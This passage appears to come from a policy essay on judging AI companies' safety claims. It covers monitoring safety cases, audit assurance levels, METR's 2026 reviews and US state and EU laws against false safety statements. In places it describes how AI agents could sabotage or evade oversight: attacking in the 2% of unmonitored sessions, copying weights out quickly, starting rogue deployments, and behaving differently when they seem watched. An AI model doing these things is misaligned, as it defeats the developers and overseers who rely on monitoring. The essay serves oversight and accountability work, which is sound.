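GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring, and concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either system works from the published information. Anthropic reports how often monitors flag planted attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged record before any person reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently, which proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

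OpenAI's other figures are also hard to interpret. According to IT Brief Australia, the company monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the most serious kind. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, but a low alert rate doesn't show how much the monitor missed. The company can measure this by planting attacks, because it then knows how many the monitor should have caught.

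The following case for an invented company uses the measurements GovAI recommends and adds false alarms, known gaps and grounds for withdrawal.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Reviewers notice most attempts at serious sabotage by the company's own agents within two days |
| Scope | Coding and research agents on company servers, with the models and monitor settings in use on 1 November |
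| Share covered | 98% of 2 million sessions a month |
| Planted tests | Of 300 attacks, the monitor flagged 270, people received 240, and they escalated 216 as serious |
| False alarms | 400 harmless sessions a month reach reviewers |
| Response time | Reviewers escalate half of the detected attacks within 6 hours and 95% within two days |
| Known gaps | Agents on staff laptops, and attacks spread thinly over many sessions |
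| Grounds for withdrawal | Coverage below 95%, escalation of planted attacks below 65%, or a real attack that the monitor saw and cleared |

The company could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, because the monitor flagged 270 of 300 attacks. But people recognised and escalated only 216, or 72%. With 300 tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 77%. Only 95% of those escalations came within two days, so the rate that matches the claim is about 68%.

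Multiplying coverage by the recognition rate assumes that real attacks are spread evenly over all sessions. If they were, reviewers would eventually recognise 98% of 72%, or about 71%. But an agent that could tell which sessions were unmonitored would attack in that 2%, which is 40,000 sessions a month, and nobody would notice. What those sessions are used for matters more than how many there are. The gap is small if they are harmless experiments on laptops without access to anything important, but the claim is close to worthless if they include work by the team that trains the next model.

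False alarms also make reviewers more likely to miss real sabotage. If agents attempted sabotage three times a month, reviewers would receive two or three genuine cases among 400 harmless ones, and people who dismiss 99% of what they read get into the habit of dismissing it. In the planted tests, reviewers had already dismissed 24 of the 240 attacks that reached them. If the company made the monitor more sensitive, it would have to hire more reviewers or accept more careless reviews.

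Two days may be fast enough for catching an agent that slowly skews a research project, but an agent that copies the model's weights to an outside server could finish within an hour. The claim is therefore only that reviewers will notice sabotage. A claim that they will stop it needs different evidence.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the planted attacks resemble real ones. GovAI makes this resemblance a condition for trusting the other numbers. A company that writes its own attacks can unintentionally make them too easy, and here the real attacker would be a capable model that may know how monitors work. AISI's guidance concerns users who try to misuse a model, but its precaution of having someone outside the team try hard to get past the safeguard applies here too.

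The original sentence turns out to be false, because 2% of activity isn't monitored. Its replacement is much less impressive, but it is specific enough for a critic to test.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader of this case still has to trust the company's numbers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far an audit goes beyond taking the company's word. The example findings below paraphrase those in the paper.

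| Level | Length | Access | Independence | Deception it could expose | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | Almost none | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
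| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | Accredited auditors with several sources of revenue, and waiting periods for people who change sides | Cherry-picked results, but not a long-running cover-up | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | Several auditors, paid by someone other than the company; an oversight body can inspect the audit | Most concealment | Records of computing power show no secret training run above an agreed size |
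| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all hardware, and inspections at short notice | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Hardware records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous abilities |

The level a rater needs depends on the feature. AAL-1 access is enough to attack a misuse filter, since testers can work from outside and compare the model with and without the filter. Checking a claim that graders never read a model's reasoning requires at least the training logs available at AAL-2. An auditor at AAL-2 would still miss a training run that the company had hidden, because the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying.

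Even an accurate audit can give the wrong impression of a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and describe an auditor who examines the flagship product while a riskier version with different filters runs elsewhere. A company may also change a filter's threshold after the audit, or secure its public service but leave the model weights exposed. An audit should therefore earn credit only for the product and version that the auditor examined.

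As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditing as they define it did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, few looked at safeguards or company practices, and nearly all assessments were one-off. They counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by about mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. With prompt investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure about both. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

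Many of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if demand grew. But they also know the work better than most, and they go against that interest by describing how little current assessments can show.

### An illustrative credit scale

A rater could combine the two proposals by capping the credit for each feature according to the strength of the evidence. The scale below is illustrative, and its order matters more than its numbers.

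| Best evidence for the feature | Most credit, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A statement or a ticked box | 0 |
| A description precise enough to be wrong, with scope, coverage and known gaps | 2 |
| An internal test of the whole safeguard, published in enough detail for others to repeat | 5 |
| The same, after outsiders have checked the unpublished records | 7 |
| An independent test of the deployed version within the past six months | 10 |

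The result then determines how much of that credit the company gets. If the invented company publishes its planted tests and a rater simply multiplies the available credit by the catch rate, the company gets 68% of 5, or 3.4. If it then lets outsiders plant harder attacks and its reviewers catch only 55% in time, it gets 55% of 10, or 5.5. The worse result earns more credit because the rater has much better reason to believe it. Inviting outsiders would reduce the company's credit only if the catch rate fell below 34%. A rater could also refuse all credit below some minimum rate, since a monitor that misses most attacks isn't much of a safeguard.

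On the published evidence, Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring would probably earn no more than 2, because neither company has reported results from testing the whole process with planted attacks. In an outside test of Anthropic's monitors in March 2026, a METR researcher working inside the company disabled or fooled some of them with modest effort, though METR (2026) judged that current models would find this very hard. The monitors covered by that test could have earned up to 10, less a deduction for the failures, until the test lapsed in September under the six-month rule.

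If a statement earns no credit, a company that only claims to have a filter loses the 1 that the claim cost in the earlier worked example, even if nobody ever checks. The company may then be tempted to present a flattering internal test, which ranks higher on the scale. If faking one costs nothing extra, it yields 5 − 1 − qL, which is more than the honest builder's gain of 1 whenever qL is below 3. With L at 20, a rater needs to catch the fake at least 15% of the time to remove this advantage. The third row of the scale therefore requires enough detail to repeat the test. A rater who has one test in five repeated would reach that figure, provided the repetition usually exposes a fake.

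### What outside reviewers found in 2026

Most of the external reviews published this year came from METR. In March, it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report generally represented the evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

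METR's review in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

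A rating that recorded only the conclusions would have shown that Anthropic and its reviewer agreed. A rater who gives credit for evidence should have given the original report little, although the model was probably safe in this respect. Anthropic deserves some separate credit for showing its work to a reviewer who was free to call it inadequate.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this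 an improvement on earlier arrangements.

METR also disclosed the compromises it made. Any company could have withdrawn unannounced before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether another one started and left. Companies could redact details, and METR objected only when a redaction seemed important. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which limits the report's use for a rating meant to compare them.

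METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's account of its training faults. But outside review isn't yet routine, even at companies that have tried it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, may request an external review of its risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

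### Who can audit, and who pays

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. The largest developers can easily afford this, but a small one may not be able to, and would then score badly on a scale like the one above however good its safeguards were. In the worked example, an outside test that cost the company 2 would turn the honest builder's gain of 1 into a loss of 1. A rater can reduce this problem by accepting cheap tests of single features in place of full audits, such as repeating 300 planted attacks, which should cost far less than months of interviews.

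Money doesn't immediately produce auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Many people with those skills own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but would let them contribute as specialists if they disclose the stake. They also suggest that several organisations pool their expertise under one lead auditor. These proposals are a sensible compromise for a young field, but it would be hard to call a report independent if shareholders wrote most of it.

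AI companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, are the standard warnings about accountants who rely on a few large clients. Other professions often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist auditor might be unable to stay under that limit. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, but they accept that this isn't enough because an auditor may still hope for the next contract. They wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

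The problem goes beyond fees, because METR relies on good working relationships with companies for access and says that this influenced its judgments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Chiodo objects that people who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Yet he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and such access is difficult to get without some of the familiarity he warns about. Rotating the auditors, or having a second team check their work from outside, would probably help more than keeping them out of the company's offices.

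People may distrust evaluators even when they are independent of companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A rater who uses several auditors with different backgrounds is less exposed to this complaint and to any one auditor's mistakes.

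### Secrets, expiry and persuasion

AI companies have real secrets to protect, but other industries show theirs to auditors. In mergers, for example, separate "clean teams" examine confidential files without passing them to people who could exploit them. A reviewer who has seen both the full and redacted versions of a report can tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's earlier sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic withhold security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right gives up on safety at the start. That seems too strong, as long as the auditor can report that the company removed something important. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the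 auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may. This treats silence as bad news, in line with the remedy that Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests.

Findings also go out of date. If an audit begins on the day a model is released and takes two months, and the company replaces the model after four, the finding is current for half of the model's life. If the audit takes four months, the finding is never current. Brundage and colleagues would set the schedule by what the audit checks, with a yearly review of how a company makes decisions, a fresh review at each major release and automatic checks of anything that changes daily. A certificate would name the model version and settings it covers and lapse when either changes. In the invented monitoring case, the company would need to repeat the planted attacks whenever it replaced its agents or its monitor, which a program could largely do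 overnight.

Newer models also make even a current test harder to trust. Transluce reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI labs tended to be more cautious. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but that newer models' reasoning no longer does. Chiodo would sample how models behave when nothing suggests they are being watched. Steinhardt replies that random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems. A rater could use both announced tests and random samples, and be suspicious if a safeguard did much better in the announced tests.

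Another weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it and knows what conclusion it wants. A long document full of numbered claims can impress a rater who lacks the time to check them, and a company that can afford skilled writers will produce a more convincing one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* counts the explicit argument as a protection because it helps outsiders find the gaps. In METR's May review, for example, the reviewers could identify the survey as the weak support and explain why, but this worked because experts read the case closely. A rater without such experts should give little credit for the document and more for a critical review of it, ideally by someone whose job was to argue against its conclusion.

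Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. Three US states have also laid the foundation for third-party audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. On the scale above, a company would earn no credit for hiring an auditor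 until the auditor had reported what they tested, on which version, and what got through.

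## Laws that penalise false safety claims

The White House accord on auditors is voluntary, but some false safety claims now carry legal penalties. A law can raise both the cost and the likelihood of being caught, the two factors that determined whether lying was worthwhile in the earlier worked example. It can impose fines, and an attorney general who sues can obtain internal records that a private rater can only request.

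### Three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

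All three laws define a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
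| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned for all frontier developers | Same | Same |
| False statements about following the company's own framework | Banned for large developers | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Some exceptions | Conflicts with federal contracts | Academic research at accredited New York colleges; a state research consortium | Companies may follow equivalent federal rules instead |

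The penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that lied about its misuse filter would break all three laws but face no fine for the lie under any of them.

Amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million. For the smallest company that can be fined, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a good safeguard costs $8 million to build, a single $1 million fine wouldn't make lying unprofitable even if the state caught every liar, although a lawsuit would also bring legal costs and bad press.

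### What counts as a false statement

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. New York and Illinois use the same words. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

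A false claim about a filter against biological weapons would therefore be covered, and one about the security of model weights probably would be too, but false claims about a text watermark or alerts to parents would not. It is less clear whether a false claim that graders never read a model's reasoning would be covered. That might depend on whether the company relied on that reasoning to control catastrophic risks.

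The ban exempts a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was also "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone isn't enough. Suppose a company says that no grader reads its model's reasoning and later finds that one did. It would have a fairly good defence if it had checked a thousand training episodes before making the claim, but a court might find the claim unreasonable if it had checked none. The exception could encourage companies to test their safeguards before describing them, though this depends on how strictly courts read "reasonable".

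The laws also make promises partly enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined for not following it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This rule now makes it harder to weaken a framework without clearly explaining why, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025.

However, a company can reduce its risk of violating these laws by promising less. New York's law addresses this slightly better than those of California and Illinois, which require a framework to describe how the company "approaches" subjects such as safeguards and outside testing. The New York text requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them (New York State Senate, 2026). A regulator could cite that wording against a framework full of "may" and "as appropriate".

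### Who would notice a false claim

In California and New York, a false claim could go uncorrected until an employee, journalist or outside tester exposes it. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer without such duties who knows that a filter is switched off might have to rely on older whistleblower laws. New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

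From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will have an auditor check each company's compliance with the whole section that contains the ban on false statements. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit measures compliance, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

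The other two states, California and New York, considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) blames the removal of New York's audit requirement on strong influence from industry.

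The sponsor of New York's amended law has since tried to bring outside checks back. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would have a verifier report each year on whether a company's public statements about catastrophic risk are inconsistent with its findings. From 2029, companies could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The New York State Assembly (2026) sent a matching bill to committee in July. Of all these measures, this proposal comes closest to checking the claims that raters now take on trust.

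### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal grants. An executive order can't repeal a state law. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that the White House had given no indication of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money.

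Congress could override state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft that would override state laws temporarily. AP reported that key members of both parties criticised the draft harshly. In July, House members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

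The state approach has some support from people who are usually wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### What EU regulators can demand

The state laws mainly govern what companies tell the public, while the EU's AI Act puts more weight on what they can show a regulator. Its strictest duties apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must test their models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, and secure the models against theft. They must also keep technical documentation, including test results, for the European Commission's AI Office.

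A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each such model. The report, which is close to a safety case, explains why the model's risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. But the code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a private rater may see little of the evidence.

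The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a company to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information is enough to justify a fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

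### The New Mexico verdict against Meta

Ordinary consumer law can cover safety claims that the frontier AI laws do not. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for young users and by taking unconscionable advantage of children. The jury set civil penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal, so the amount may change.

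The case was about social media, not AI, but its evidence makes it a useful example. State investigators had posed as child users to see what happened on the platforms, and the state could compare Meta's public statements with its internal documents. AI raters seldom have both kinds of evidence for the same claim.

It also shows how much the total penalty depends on how a law counts violations. The New Mexico statute allows at most $5,000 per violation, so $375 million implies at least 75,000 violations. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the same total would take 375. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a false sentence repeated in a system card, a blog post and an interview counts as one violation or three.

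Consumer law is weaker against vague claims. American courts often treat general boasts as "puffery", meaning claims that no reasonable customer would rely on. A company therefore takes much less legal risk by saying "we take safety seriously" than by saying "our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons", although raters can test only the second claim.

### Europe's rules on green claims

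EU Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans broad environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans sustainability labels that don't come from a public authority or a certification scheme with independent checks. A company that advertises a future environmental target needs a detailed public plan and an independent expert who regularly reviews its progress.

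Two further bans would fit AI claims well. Traders can't make an environmental claim about a whole product when it is true of only one part. An AI company would be doing something similar if it advertised a misuse filter that runs on its consumer app but not on the version it sells to developers. Traders also can't present something the law requires of every product of that type as a special feature, as an AI company might now do with a watermark in the EU.

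The directive doesn't cover claims that a chatbot is safe. Those would usually fall under the EU's older general rules on misleading consumers, which let a court or regulator demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. This is similar to a safety rating giving no credit for a bare statement. A separate proposal to make companies get environmental claims verified before publishing them stalled in 2025.

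### Better evidence or vaguer claims

Critics of these laws worry that companies will say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all, particularly if their views differ from prevailing opinion.

Canada offers some evidence for this concern. In June 2024, it began requiring companies to have adequate support for environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil-sands producers, responded by removing almost everything from its website. The following year, the Royal Bank of Canada dropped its C$500 billion sustainable-finance target. It cited the new law, but also acknowledged that its method might not have measured some of that finance properly. The public probably lost some accurate information along with some unreliable claims. These two prominent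 cases don't show how most companies reacted.

The state AI laws limit this retreat by requiring some disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. A company may still give fewer interviews and write less informative blog posts, which would be a loss if its staff had been speaking frankly. It may also fill the required summaries with cautious generalities.

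The Future of Life Institute found that leading AI developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and no study appears to have measured whether companies' claims have become more accurate under it.

Liability seems most likely to improve evidence when the law also specifies what a company must report and has someone check it. Fines alone favour the company with the vaguest wording. Raters can counter this by comparing each framework with the version it replaced, and giving less credit if the company has reduced its legal risk by changing "we will test" to "we may test".
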